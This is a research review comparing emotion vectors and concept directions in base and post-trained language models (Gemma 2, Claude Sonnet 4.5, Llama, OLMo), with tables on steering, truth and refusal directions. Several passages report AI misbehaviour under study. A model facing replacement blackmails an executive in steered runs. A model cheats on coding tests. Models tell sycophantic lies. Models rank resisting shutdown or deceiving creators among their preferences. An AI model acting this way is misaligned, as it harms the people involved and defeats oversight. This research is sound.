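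Of the six models, only the 27B base model was trained purely to predict the next token of existing text. Google distilled the two smaller base models from a larger one and tuned the instruct models. If this difference in training caused the 27B base model's departures, base models from other families that were trained without distillation should show similar ones. Hollowell leaves the cause open and proposes running the same comparison on a second family.

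The available evidence suggests that changes to the output matrix play little role in emotion geometry. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analysed the main directions of this matrix and found them virtually identical in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, tuning changed them substantially. Several directions that promoted only punctuation and brackets in the base model promoted Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model. Yet the emotion tables of the two Qwen versions correlate at .975 in Jeong's study. Tuning can evidently change how a model turns activations into words while the emotion geometry halfway through its layers stays nearly the same.

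### Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, which gave nine categories including neutral. They found the main axes of variation in the models' activations on these sentences, then ranked the nine categories along each axis.

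Tuning largely preserves the order of the emotions. The rankings of base and instruct Llama on the first three axes correlate at .73, .82 and .81. But base Llama's rankings correlate about as well with those of base OLMo 2, an unrelated model (.75, .86 and .77). Rankings from different layers of base Llama don't agree much better (.87, .83 and .80). These results support a rough order common to these models, but they are weak evidence that tuning preserved anything specific to Llama.

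Reichman and colleagues also report more distorted distances after tuning, which Hollowell describes as distances between neighbouring emotions. The measure doesn't compare a base model with its instruct version, however. For each model separately, it compares distances between activations on human-written text with the corresponding distances on the rewritten sentences:

stretch = distance on human text / distance on rewritten sentences

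A stretch of 1 means that the two distances are equal. Stress is the sum of the squared differences between the distances, divided by the sum of the squared distances, so lower is better. The first three columns of figures below are averages for English texts. The last column counts how many of the nine human-written datasets, which span six languages, Reichman and colleagues flagged for extreme distortion.

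| Model | Cosine between matching emotions | Stress | Average stretch | Extreme distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | .84 | .15 | 0.97 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | .93 | .22 | 0.78 | 4 of 9 |
| OLMo 2 base | .88 | .59 | 1.46 | 0 of 9 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | .90 | .32 | not given | 9 of 9 |

After tuning, an emotion's direction in human-written text agrees better with its direction in the rewritten sentences. The results for distances are mixed. Stress rises in Llama and falls in OLMo 2 (the paper's text is inconsistent about OLMo 2, but its tables show a fall). Average stretch is lower in Llama instruct, but that average covers only two datasets, news headlines (0.52) and tweets (1.04), because it excludes datasets with extreme distortion.

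The number of extreme cases clearly rises in both families. Reichman and colleagues conclude that tuning OLMo 2 improves the overall alignment of emotions but damages their local arrangement. Another possible explanation is that a few distances between rewritten sentences are close to zero, and the formula gives enormous values when it divides by them. When Reichman and colleagues reduced OLMo 2 instruct's activations to 50 dimensions, the average stretch was 882 with a standard deviation of 3,055, which suggests that a minority of huge ratios dominates the average. Tiny distances barely affect stress, so it could fall at the same time. The median stretch would show whether most distances became more distorted.

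### What could explain the remaining differences?

Sampling noise can explain only part of the mismatch in Gemma 2, because the base and instruct planes differ more than planes from two samples of stories within one model. Independent noise at each model size also couldn't produce the .81 correlation between the rankings across sizes. Noise from the shared stories could, so the lack of a reference for individual emotions matters.

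The assistant's character might also explain which emotions move most. Hollowell cites the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in which post-training draws out an assistant character from a repertoire the base model already has. This account predicts that the overall geometry survives tuning, and it does. By extension, tuning should mostly move emotions that matter to the assistant's role, such as guilt in a model that often apologizes. The high ranks of guilty and regretful fit this, and tuning also makes those emotions less active on neutral text at 27B. But kindness and compassion also matter to an assistant, and their family never leads the ranking. The account should also predict the direction in which each emotion moves, but displacement can't test this because it measures only distance.

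Output specialization predicts that the differences are concentrated near the end of the network and grow when the input is a request. The results for Gemma 2 9B on instructions support both predictions for activations in general. For emotion geometry, only the concentration near the end has been tested, and at 27B the base model changes rather than the instruct model. Output specialization also doesn't explain why "guilty" and "regretful" move two thirds of the way through the network.

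How far each emotion vector moves might depend more on the content of the post-training data than on any character the model acquires. If the data contains many apologies, for example, training on them could be enough to shift the vectors for regret. On this account, the vectors for the emotions that occur most often in the data should move furthest. Nobody has tested this, but OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers could count its emotion words and compare the counts with displacement. The test would need a longer list of emotions than Reichman and colleagues' nine categories, which include neither guilt nor regret.

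Such counts couldn't separate the data's content from the assistant's character, because an assistant's apologies are part of both. To separate them, researchers could train a base model further on ordinary fiction that is full of apologies but has no assistant in it, and measure the same displacements. If "guilty" and "regretful" moved as they do in Gemma 2, the assistant's character wouldn't be needed to explain their movement.

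## Does tuning change how strongly emotion vectors are active, even where their arrangement stays the same?

Tuning changes how strongly emotion vectors are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the vectors for brooding, gloomy and sad more active and those for playful, enthusiastic and spiteful less active. In Gemma 2, where the arrangement of emotions stays nearly the same, activity shifted by a similar amount on average. But it shifted for different emotions than in Claude, and the 27B model's shifts have little in common with those of the smaller models. So there is little evidence so far that tuning has a typical emotional effect.

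### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues computed one set of emotion vectors from the post-trained model and applied it to both versions. Their prompts were messages to an AI assistant, some neutral questions and others emotionally charged, such as one from a user who has stopped seeing friends because only the AI "really listens". They took the activation at the colon token after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. An emotion's reading is the cosine between its vector and that activation. The table gives average readings over all the prompts for 12 of the 171 emotions.

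| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −.0136 | .0267 | +.0403 |
| Gloomy | .0023 | .0329 | +.0307 |
| Reflective | −.0038 | .0261 | +.0299 |
| Vulnerable | .0094 | .0382 | +.0288 |
| Serene | .0186 | .0409 | +.0223 |
| Empathetic | .0348 | .0495 | +.0147 |
| Worried | −.0181 | −.0038 | +.0143 |
| Guilty | .0014 | −.0006 | −.0019 |
| Happy | .0113 | −.0063 | −.0176 |
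| Enthusiastic | .0058 | −.0214 | −.0272 |
| Playful | −.0024 | −.0304 | −.0279 |
| Spiteful | −.0055 | −.0359 | −.0304 |

Brooding rose the most, from about 140th place among the 171 emotions to 19th. Sofroniew and colleagues describe an overall move toward lower valence and lower arousal, in which introspective emotions rise and outwardly expressive ones fall. The split between introspective and expressive emotions fits the numbers better than valence and arousal do. Serene, thankful and peaceful all rose by about .02 although they are pleasant, and distressed, tormented and anxious rose by about .015 although they are not low in arousal. The introspective-expressive split also has exceptions, since embarrassed, humiliated and mortified all fell.

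These figures are changes from the base model, and the post-trained model's actual levels look less gloomy than the changes do. Its highest reading is for "empathetic", as in the base model, followed by "sympathetic" and "serene". Some readings that rose, such as the one for "worried", are still negative but closer to zero.

The changes on neutral and charged prompts correlate at .90 across emotions, though they are somewhat larger on charged prompts. Adding one fixed vector to every activation would produce nearly this pattern without changing the similarity table. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training applies a consistent transformation that doesn't depend on context. That may be right, but every prompt has the same format and every reading comes from the same token, so a general change in how the model handles that format would also shift the readings by similar amounts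 on every prompt. Measuring both versions on ordinary prose would show how much of the shift remains without the format.

Emotion vector activations correlate less well between the base and post-trained versions, at .83 on neutral prompts and .67 on emotionally charged ones. The .67 correlation means the base activations account for only 45% of the variation in the post-trained ones, though Sofroniew and colleagues describe the activations as largely preserved.

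Another complication is that Sofroniew and colleagues use a single set of vectors, from the post-trained model, for both versions. They assume that the vectors keep their meaning across post-training and don't measure whether the directions moved. If the vectors fit the base model less well, its readings would be closer to zero. The base readings do span a narrower range, .063 against .094, but a real change in strength could also cause that. Repeating the comparison with vectors from the base model would help tell these explanations apart. The study also doesn't compare the two versions' similarity tables, so the evidence for Claude covers strength but not arrangement.

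On individual prompts, the shifts accompany differences in the replies. When a user calls the assistant "basically perfect", post-training lowers the readings for happy, excited and jubilant and raises those for vulnerable, uneasy and troubled. The base model's reply starts with "I'm flattered by your kind words", while the post-trained model's reply describes the praise as inaccurate and uncomfortable. When a prompt asks how the model feels about Anthropic retiring it, the base model's reply accepts the decision, while the post-trained model's reply describes obsolescence as unsettling. These examples are only illustrations, because Sofroniew and colleagues picked prompts where the readings changed a lot and show one reply from each version. In the retirement example, the base model already answers as an AI assistant made by Anthropic, so both replies come from some version of an assistant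 character.

### Is a shift of .04 large?

Steering experiments on the post-trained model suggest that a change as small as .04 in a cosine can matter. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average length, so adding an emotion vector at a strength of .05 raises that emotion's cosine by roughly .05. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmails him in 72% of runs with the desperate vector added at a strength of .05, and in none with the calm vector added at the same strength.

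Post-training's largest shifts are nearly as big as this steering. But the two emotions that matter in this scenario each shifted by only about a tenth of the steering strength. Desperate fell by .0056 and calm rose by .0040. Both changes are in the direction that makes blackmail less likely, but may be too small to have much effect. The comparison is also rough, because the shifts are averages over other prompts, measured at one token in each, whereas steering continues while the model writes.

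The combined effect of many shifts is even harder to predict. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect training away from sycophantic enthusiasm (sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear). In their steering experiments, adding the happy, loving or calm vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting any of them made the model harsher. Post-training lowered the activation of the happy vector by .018, which fits their suggestion, but raised loving by .006 and calm by .004.

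### Why Gemma 2's profiles look almost identical

Hollowell ran a similar test on Gemma 2, using the base and instruct versions at each size on the same 500 neutral dialogues. The emotion vectors came from the instruct model, without the cleanup step. Hollowell averaged each dialogue's activations from the 50th token onward, took the cosine with each emotion vector, and averaged the cosines over the dialogues. This gives each model a profile of 171 average cosines, one per emotion vector. The table shows the correlation between the base and instruct profiles, with and without first subtracting each model's own mean activation.

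| Size | Original readings | Mean activation subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | .9967 | .833 |
| 9B | .9993 | −.121 |
| 27B | .9987 | .954 |

Some algebra explains why the two columns differ so much. Let x_i be the activation on dialogue i, and let v̂_e be the vector for emotion e, scaled to length 1. The reading for that emotion is

(1/n) Σ (x_i/‖x_i‖)·v̂_e = u·v̂_e

Here u is the average of the n activations after each has been scaled to length 1. A model's profile therefore depends on one vector, u. Its length is about .94, close to the maximum of 1 it would reach if every activation pointed in the same direction. So u mostly reflects what the dialogues have in common, such as being neutral English conversations. The base and instruct profiles match because the two models represent that common content in nearly the same way.

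Readings can shift even when the correlations are this high. If the shifts are unrelated to the base readings, a correlation of .9987 implies that the shifts vary across emotions about 5% as much as the readings do. Gemma's readings vary widely, so 5% of that variation may not be small. Hollowell averaged the size of the shifts over each third of the network and got values from .005 to .015. The average over Claude's 171 published shifts is .013.

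Subtracting the mean activation x̄ changes what the readings measure. The differences x_i − x̄ add up to exactly zero, so their average projection onto any emotion vector is also zero. Something is left over only because the cosine scales each difference to length 1 before averaging:

u′ = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)/‖x_i − x̄‖

This scaling gives dialogues near the average more weight than unusual ones, and u′ is the small imbalance that results, with a length of about .02. The second column therefore compares how typical dialogues differ from unusual ones, which has no obvious connection to emotional tone. It doesn't compare how active the emotions are on typical text, because the subtraction has set that level to zero in both models.

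Because u′ is so short, a few coordinates can determine its direction. At 9B, excluding the single coordinate that varies most across dialogues raises the correlation from −.121 to .77, and excluding the top two raises it to .92. When Hollowell excluded the twenty most variable coordinates in each version, 21 distinct coordinates in all, the correlation rose to .96. Excluding 200 random sets of 21 coordinates never had the same effect. The remaining profiles from two halves of the dialogues correlate at .975 in the base model and .983 in the instruct model, so what remains isn't noise.

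Neither the correlation of −.121 at 9B nor the correlation of .954 at 27B is therefore evidence of how much tuning changed the model's emotional activity.

### Which emotions shifted in Gemma 2?

At 27B, the ten emotions that tuning lowered most on neutral dialogues are nostalgic, regretful, remorseful, guilty, sympathetic, reflective, sentimental, self-critical, jealous and sorry. The ten it raised most are resigned, docile, indifferent, nervous, patient, sensitive, anxious, uneasy, unnerved and mad. Half of the ten it lowered most involve guilt, and three of those (regretful, remorseful and guilty) are also among the emotions that tuning moves furthest in the emotion geometry. Hollowell calculated the two results separately. They don't agree for vindictive, vengeful and spiteful, which move furthest in the geometry at 27B but rank only 21st, 25th and 44th among the lowered emotions.

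The shifts agree poorly across Gemma 2 sizes. Those at 2B and 9B correlate at .54, but the 27B shifts correlate at only .23 with those at 2B and .17 with those at 9B. The Gemma 2 shifts also correlate at most weakly with Claude's (−.24 at 2B, +.23 at 9B and +.03 at 27B). Spiteful fell more than any other emotion in Claude but had the fourth-largest rise in Gemma 2 2B. Reflective had one of the three largest rises in Claude but one of the largest falls in Gemma 2 27B.

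A correlation of .54 across 171 emotions is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the emotions shifted independently, because many emotion vectors point in similar directions and therefore shift together. Hollowell estimates that the variance among the vectors is effectively shared by between 6.9 and 8.4 directions in the six models. Each set of shifts is the projection of a single vector, the difference between the instruct and base versions' u. If two such difference vectors were random and unrelated, the correlation between their shifts would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√k for k effective directions, or about .36 for k of 7 or 8.

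This estimate is rough, because Hollowell counted the directions after the cleanup but took the readings without it. By this estimate, the correlations with Claude and with 27B are no larger than chance would produce, and the correlation of .54 is only one and a half standard deviations from zero. The .90 correlation between Claude's neutral and charged prompts is much harder to explain by chance.

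Differences in method could also explain why the Gemma and Claude results differ. Hollowell averaged over the tokens of neutral dialogues, while Sofroniew and colleagues used one token before a reply, often after an emotional message. A follow-up by Hollowell suggests that these differences matter. From the 27B dialogue results, Hollowell predicted that tuning would also lower the activity of five emotion vectors at a token just before the model's reply in twelve short scenarios. All five fell, but the combined one-sided p-value for the three primary ones (regretful, remorseful and guilty) was .056. Hollowell had not set a significance threshold beforehand, but adopted .05 after seeing this value and graded the prediction as null.

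The fall in all five is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors for regret, remorse and guilt are similar and tend to move together. The rest of the ranking changed a great deal. Regretful, remorseful and guilty ranked only 35th, 56th and 58th among the lowered emotions in the scenarios, and only jealous and nostalgic were in the top ten both times. Changing the text and the token can reorder the list this much within one pair of models, so the differences between Gemma and Claude don't show that their developers' training had different emotional effects.

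### Shifts at different depths

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude's shifts are larger in later layers because activations at the colon in those layers reflect the tone of the upcoming reply, which post-training is especially likely to change. Gemma 2's shifts don't grow steadily with depth. The table shows the average absolute shift Hollowell found in each third of the network.

| Size | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
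|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | .0122 | .0131 | .0072 |
| 9B | .0098 | .0050 | .0056 |
| 27B | .0135 | .0106 | .0152 |

This is consistent with the explanation for Claude, because Hollowell averaged over tokens throughout a dialogue, and most of those tokens don't come just before a reply.

Claude and Gemma 2 do share one pattern. In Claude, the emotions that shift in early layers are largely different from those that shift later, so a chart of correlations between layers splits into two blocks. Hollowell looked for the best such split in each Gemma 2 pair. Shifts at layers on the same side of the split correlate at .53 to .65 on average, compared with −.09 to .14 for layers on opposite sides. Searching for the best split will always find some difference, so Hollowell repeated the search 2,000 times at each size with the layers in random order. Only one shuffle, at 2B, produced a difference as large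 as the real one.

The split's location varies from layer 16 of 46 in the 27B model to layer 23 of 26 in the 2B model, and Hollowell doesn't interpret it. Because of the split, a list of raised and lowered emotions describes only part of a network. The 27B list above comes from layer 31, and a list from layer 10 would probably look quite different.

### Expressed distress

The emotion a model expresses in its writing may not match its internal readings. According to Hollowell, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) evaluated expressed distress in base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 at 12B and 27B in *Gemma Needs Help*, then reduced it with preference optimization. Because this training specifically targeted distress, the result doesn't establish how ordinary post-training affects it. The models are also from a later generation than those Hollowell studied, so Hollowell's readings can't show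 whether their emotion vectors changed too.

If a model expresses less distress after tuning, its distress vectors may have become less active, or it may have stopped putting that activity into words. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that an emotion vector can be active without the text expressing that emotion. They gave Claude programming tasks with tests that it could pass by cheating. Adding the desperate vector made cheating more likely, yet the example transcript contains no sign of desperation. They warn that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to conceal the underlying representations without removing them.

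### One pair of models with opposite behaviour

Jeong's claim that differences in behaviour arise downstream of the emotion representation comes from comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Llama 3.2 3B. One model gave in to a user's pressure on eight of ten questions and the other on two. That gap is unlikely to be chance, since one that large would occur only about 2% of the time if both models were equally likely to give in.

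Qwen and Llama also differed on a second test. Jeong asked for answers in a set form, such as exactly three sentences or only bullet points, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. Qwen averaged .61 and Llama .85. Part of that gap may come from the choice of scenarios, because Jeong excluded constraints that a model couldn't follow at all, leaving six scenarios for Qwen and eight for Llama.

Jeong describes the correlation between the two models' emotion tables, .813, as slightly above the average for the mature instruct models, but it is slightly below that average, which is .834. Jeong acknowledges testing only one pair. One pair can disprove the claim that opposite behaviour always comes with very different emotion geometry, but showing that behaviour and geometry are independent would require comparing how they vary across many models. If pairs that behave alike have tables that correlate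 at .9, for example, .813 would suggest a connection. Jeong's five mature instruct models form ten pairs, so behaviour scores for all five would allow a first check of whether larger differences in behaviour go with lower correlations between tables.

A correlation of .813 leaves about a third of the variation in one table's ranks unexplained by the other's, and the difference in behaviour could depend on that third. It could also depend on how strongly the emotion vectors are active. For example, Qwen might have a much higher reading for docile than Llama when a user insists on a wrong answer, and the similarity tables wouldn't show it. Researchers can't check this by applying Qwen's vectors directly to Llama, because the two models don't share coordinates. A base model and its instruct version would make a better test, since the same vectors can be applied to both.

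### From arrangement to behaviour

Matching similarity tables show only that the base and instruct models arrange emotions the same way. For example, if guilt is close to remorse and far from joy in the base model, it is in the instruct model too. The tables don't show when either model activates guilt, how strongly, or what later layers do with it. Drawing conclusions about behaviour requires an intervention such as steering.

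Sofroniew and colleagues provide some of the best causal evidence for a base model. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and used the choices to score each activity. In the post-trained model, activities that more strongly activated the blissful vector tended to score higher (a correlation of .71), and those that more strongly activated the hostile vector tended to score lower (−.74). They then added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens of half the activities. Adding blissful raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding hostile lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at .85 with how closely its activation had tracked preference before steering.

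In the base model, the same correlation is .87. The vectors came from the post-trained model, so this is also evidence that the two versions share emotion directions. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise found that adding a pain direction changes what base models write. Emotion directions can therefore influence output before any post-training. But the steering strength in the preference experiment was .5, more than ten times the largest shift that post-training produced in Claude, so the experiment doesn't show that shifts as small as those from post-training change what a model prefers.

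The two versions have similar preferences, except that the post-trained model ranks unsafe and misaligned activities much lower. The table compares four of the 64 activities by rank rather than score, because Sofroniew and colleagues scored the base model's choices by a different rule. The last two columns give the blissful and hostile readings for each activity, with the base model first.

| Activity | Rank in base | Rank in post-trained | Blissful | Hostile |
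|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty or possible error | 2 | 1 | .012, .004 | −.005, −.008 |
| Being free from human oversight | 23 | 55 | .006, .000 | .012, .011 |
| Resisting shutdown or modification | 24 | 51 | −.002, −.009 | .009, .008 |
| Deceiving its creators about its capabilities | 33 | 62 | −.008, −.014 | .021, .019 |

After post-training, being free from oversight fell 32 places in the preference ranking, while admitting uncertainty rose from second to first. But the blissful and hostile readings fell slightly for both activities, with the blissful reading down .006 for one and .008 for the other. The changes in these two readings therefore can't explain why only one activity dropped in the ranking. Other emotions might explain it, since the published figures for each activity cover only two of the 171 emotions, but post-training may also have changed these preferences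 in a way that has little to do with emotion vectors.

Researchers could test how much the shifts in emotion vector strength affect behavior by adding them to the base model. They would take the average difference between post-trained and base activations on neutral prompts, keep only the part along the emotion vectors, and add it while the base model answers. If the base model's replies to flattery became blunter, the shifts would explain at least some of the change in tone. If it still ranked being free from oversight near 23rd, something else would have to explain why the post-trained model ranks it differently.

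## Do truthfulness, refusal and other concepts also survive tuning?

The direction that separates true statements from false ones is nearly the same in a base model and its instruct version, as is the arrangement of emotions. But the direction that controls refusal, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones just before a reply, is mostly different. One proposed explanation is that tuning keeps the concepts a model needs to predict text and rebuilds those that govern the assistant's conduct. This fits most of the results, but it has trouble accounting for the assistant's character, because base models already represent something like it.

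### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports four tests, run mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The tests compared each base model with its developer's instruct version and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The researchers used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran it on the false statement again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement. If the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE, that location carried the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the network stores the fact.

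The maps from base and tuned models correlate at .967 or higher in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception (−.08) is an SFT version of Mistral that leaned towards TRUE even for false statements, so the method had nothing to locate. But the correlations lack a baseline. The maps peak at the subject, the object and the last token, which may be true of any competent model. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes many details on which two models could differ. Correlating the maps of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would show how well unrelated models agree, since both have 32 layers and split the selected city statements into tokens in the same pattern.

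Activations moved from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but activations moved the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning preserves the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

Their truthfulness direction is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. It has a high cosine between versions, but that alone doesn't establish that one version's direction works in the other. They therefore ran a transfer test, using the base model's direction in the instruct model and comparing it with the instruct model's own. They first used each direction as a probe to classify statements as true or false. Then they steered the model with it while the model judged statements, and measured how far the verdict flipped. For false statements the measure is

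effect = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

Here P is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and P′ is the same quantity after steering. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels every false statement TRUE with certainty. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each topic's direction was derived from the other five topics.

| Topic | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
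|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | .88 | .90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | .84 | .81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | .71 | .72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | .79 | .83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | .73 | .77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | .62 | .66 |

The base model's truth direction works as well as the instruct model's own, and results for Mistral are similar. On statements about cities, the base model's probe is more accurate in the instruct model (96%) than in the base model (81%). Tuning may have made truth easier to read along a direction that already existed.

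The refusal direction is the mean activation on 128 harmful requests minus the mean on 128 harmless ones. The base model's direction has very low cosine similarity with that of either tuned version. Du and colleagues tested whether a direction transfers between models by adding it to a model's activations while the model answered 100 harmless requests. A direction that works should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer, so they counted replies that opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

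| Model | Refusals with nothing added | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's direction mostly fails to transfer to the three instruct models. In Llama, the choice of token could explain part of this, because the base direction comes from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the instruct direction from the last. But in Gemma and Qwen, both directions come from the same layer and the last token, and transfer is still poor. Vector length may also matter. Du and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it, so a short base vector would have less effect whatever its direction.

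The SFT version of Llama doesn't fit the pattern, since the base direction makes it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that this version is more prone to refuse, and that later preference tuning reduced the tendency in the Instruct model. But the Instruct model isn't a later stage of the SFT one. The Allen Institute for AI trained the SFT version on its Tülu 3 data, while Meta trained the Instruct version separately from the same base. This makes another of their results more interesting: the SFT version's refusal direction produces 98% refusals in Meta's model. If each developer's training had built refusal from nothing, the two directions would have had little reason to be interchangeable. Both may have drawn on something in the base model that comparing harmful and harmless requests there doesn't reveal. (A companion test on harmful requests showed weaker transfer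 between the two.)

To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make the model's predictions more or less certain without much affecting which token ranks highest. They picked ten per model by the size and direction of the neurons' output weights, and 8 to 10 of them were the same in the base and tuned versions. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain why tuned models differ in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared only the neurons' weights. A neuron with unchanged weights can still fire more often or more strongly after tuning, which would change the model's confidence.

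### Truthfulness beyond simple statements

Du and colleagues used short, unambiguous statements, and the results differ for harder cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lies. They asked a model science and math questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

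Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detect sycophantic lies better in base models than in tuned ones. The AUC, where .5 is chance, is .74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but drops to .62 for the 70B chat model and .59 for the 8B. Qwen models show a similar drop. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why tuned models flatter more. But the probes are weak even in the base models, so these representations weren't closely aligned before tuning either.

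Changing the wording of a prompt can also shift a truth direction, without any training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding instructions to a prompt changes the geometry of truth probes and how well they transfer from arithmetic to factual questions. Du and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about simple statements in a fixed format, but Ying and colleagues' result is a reason not to generalize it to every kind of honesty.

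### Moral content and refusal in Olmo 3

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to track two concepts through training, one of which survived while the other changed. Three datasets of moral and neutral text gave three directions, which together span a moral subspace. The subspace's cosine with its form at the end of pretraining was .869 after 1,000 training steps and .999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of .757 with the base model's, and later stages barely moved it.

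The instruct model's refusal direction has a cosine of only .155 with the base model's equivalent, though this is well above the .012 expected for unrelated directions. Noise doesn't explain the low cosine, because splitting the prompts in half gives nearly the same directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) similarly found little refusal in an OLMo base model, and a working refusal direction after SFT that stayed closely aligned with the final one.

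Reblitz-Richardson compares the .155 with a figure of .999 for moral content, but the .999 measures similarity between stages of pretraining. The figure for moral content across tuning is .757. That is still far above .155, though moral content changed direction far more than Du and colleagues' results would suggest for truth. Reblitz-Richardson calls the change a rigid rotation. A cosine between subspaces can't establish that, because the directions inside the subspace could also have moved relative to one another. A similarity table for individual moral concepts would test it.

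Researchers also measured the two concepts at different parts of the input. They measured moral content at tokens in the text, and refusal at a marker token just before the assistant's reply. In the instruct models, activations at that marker token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary tokens. Tuning gives such tokens a function they didn't have in the base model, so other concepts might also look rebuilt if researchers measured them there.

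### Traits and characters already in the base model

An early comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version found mixed evidence on whether tuning changes the directions for conduct-related traits such as sycophancy and power-seeking. The 2023 post *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* used multiple-choice questions about these and other behaviours, including agreeableness and survival instinct. Each model processed every question twice, once with the answer that displays the behaviour and once with the other answer. The vector for each behaviour was the average difference in activations at the answer token.

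In the early layers, the base and chat vectors had cosines near 1. Similarity then fell, and for some behaviours it rose again to about .9 around layer 11 of 32. Plots of the vectors' main components show the two versions separating around that layer for agreeableness, myopia and sycophancy. However, the vectors describe how a model reads an answer that someone has already chosen, not what the model would choose. A base model needs to recognize flattery or ambition to predict what a character does next, so a high cosine doesn't contradict the proposal.

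It is harder to tell whether the assistant's character survives tuning. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted instruct models to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations over their replies to get a vector for each role. They then ran the replies from the instruct version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version. The main axes along which the roles vary were nearly identical in the two versions. Both versions processed the same replies, so some of this agreement could come from the wording, as with the emotion stories.

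The steering experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence. The Assistant Axis is the instruct model's mean activation when it answers as itself minus its mean activation when it plays other roles. Lu and colleagues added this axis to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models then described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual purposes. After "I would describe myself as", they gave more traits such as friendly and helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant is based mainly on helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that tuning adds associations such as being an AI.

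### Features that appear only in the instruct model

All of these studies start from a concept that the researchers chose in advance. A crosscoder instead searches for differences. It is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, each feature ideally corresponding to a concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version. For each token, the crosscoder approximates both models' activations:

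h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j + b

h_instruct ≈ Σ f_j d′_j + b′

Here f_j is the activation of feature j, which the two models share. The vectors d_j and d′_j are the feature's directions in the base and instruct models, and b and b′ are constants. If d_j is near zero but d′_j isn't, the feature seems to exist only in the instruct model.

In earlier crosscoders, features shared by both models often looked new. To keep the number of active features small, training penalized each feature by λ f_j (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖). Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty causes the error.

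One of them, which they call complete shrinkage, happens when a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose f_j is 1 and the feature's true length in one model is a. Training picks the length x that minimizes

(a − x)² + λx

The minimum is at x = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a length of 1 in the instruct model shrinks to 0.8, while a length of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero. The crosscoder then classifies the feature as new to the instruct model, even though the base model has it.

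The other, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a feature once, with one direction for each model, or split it into a base-only feature and an instruct-only feature that always activate together. The penalty is f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) either way, so it doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with exactly matching directions.

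They checked for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new feature, when rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 instruct-only features in the older kind of crosscoder failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features per batch and doesn't penalize length. Splitting a shared feature in two now takes up two of that fixed number, so training favors keeping it as one. Most of the instruct-only features in this crosscoder passed.

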